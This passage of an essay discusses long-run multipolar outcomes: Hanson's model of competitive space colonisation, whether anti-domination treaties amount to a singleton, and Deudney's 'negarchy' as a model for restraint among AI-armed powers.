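Independence might have serious drawbacks. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a wave of colonists who can't enforce claims to empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Each colony grows and then launches *N* seeds, of which one in *A* survives the journey. If the trip covers distance *x* and each generation takes time *T*, the frontier moves at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *N*/*A* is at least 1.

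If colonies at the frontier had more than one surviving seed each, some could launch earlier or aim further and still replace themselves, and they would become the new frontier. This would continue until each frontier colony left, on average, exactly one successor. Colonists at the frontier put all the resources they can into speed and tougher seeds. In one of Hanson's examples, a million seeds are as valuable as a trillion ordinary ones if they can penetrate twice as well.

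The colonists who win this race might care only about expanding. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman imagines one civilisation that fills star systems with happy people and another, the Locusts, that only wants to spread. He concludes that the Locusts would not expand much faster, because spreading happiness is little harder than just spreading.

A rough calculation supports him on speed. Suppose a colony takes 50 years to build 1,000 seeds, which fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every ten light years. If the colony aims for one seed to survive, the seeds can travel about 100 light years, and the frontier advances at 40% of the speed of light. A colony that spent half its resources on its people would launch 500 seeds, which could travel about 90 light years, and its frontier would advance only about 2% more slowly.

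Over long enough distances, a 2% difference in speed still matters. If the two civilisations began 1,000 light years apart, the slower one would reach the stars first in a region about 45,000 light years across, and the Locusts would be first everywhere else.

Hanson's result depends on colonists competing over many generations. *Space races* contrasts his short journeys with a model in which probes fly very long distances, so there are few generations and competition has less time to select the most wasteful colonists. Hanson gave his later version at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

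### When an agreement becomes a singleton

The powers on Earth might agree to punish any power that tried to dominate the others, and any that refused to join in the punishment. Each would obey because disobeying would leave it worse off. This is close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton if it is detailed enough, so a multipolar world that perfectly prevented domination might already be a singleton.

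A treaty that only forbade domination may not create a singleton, because a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, must also control things like taxation and territory. The treaty's members would still set their own taxes, pursue their own aims and compete, and nobody could use the treaty to direct the world's resources to a single project.

But enforcing even a limited treaty could require more control than its members expected. Suppose no member may own more than 40% of the world's AI chips. One member has 40 of the 100 units, and in a year it doubles its stock while the others increase theirs by half. It then has 80 of 170 units, or 47%. To get back to 40%, it has to hand over 12 units to the others, or 15% of its chips. Somebody also has to decide whether each new technology counts as a bid for domination, and faster technological change would mean more of these decisions. If one body made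 them and no member could resist, that body would be very hard to distinguish from a singleton.

Powers that physically can't dominate one another, such as two star systems too far apart to attack each other, can stay independent without agreeing on anything. A fully secure multipolar order is therefore possible, at least in principle. On Earth, where cyberattacks cross any border, security would depend much more on agreements, and an agreement that removed every risk would need nearly as much authority as a singleton. The powers could instead accept some risk. A treaty that cut the chance of consolidation to 0.01% a year without a central authority would give them a 99% chance of staying multipolar for a century, if the treaty held.

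### Restraint among republics

In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), the political theorist Daniel Deudney describes "negarchy", an order between a system of fully independent states and a single government, in which members restrain one another without any of them ruling the rest. His example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The federal government lacked the monopoly on legitimate violence that would have made the Union a full state, but the individual states had too little autonomy to form a states system. Deudney thinks negarchy offers better security than an ordinary balance of power because it guards against despotism at home as well as attack from abroad.

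According to a 2008 Carnegie Council review of Deudney's later book, *Bounding Power*, people sometimes have to build such restraints deliberately, while in other cases the setting provides them, such as through a geographical barrier or a lack of advanced weapons. Deudney argues in the book that technology has enlarged the area within which people need this protection, so security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts this with the "Weberian" view that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war.

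The American example gives some support to the Weberians. The Union lasted 74 years before it collapsed into civil war, and the North's victory consolidated power in a much stronger federal government. One case is weak evidence of how long such orders usually last, since 74 years is consistent with any constant yearly risk of collapse from about 0.07% to 4%.

Among AI powers, a negarchy might let each country keep its own AI systems and armed forces while joint inspectors checked that none was preparing to dominate the others. Ball also cites the American founders, who wanted power to check power because they didn't trust written limits alone. In the early United States, the states had their own militias, whose members could refuse an order. If one company supplied the AI for every country's forces, whoever controlled that company might disable all these checks at once, even if the constitution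 didn't change.
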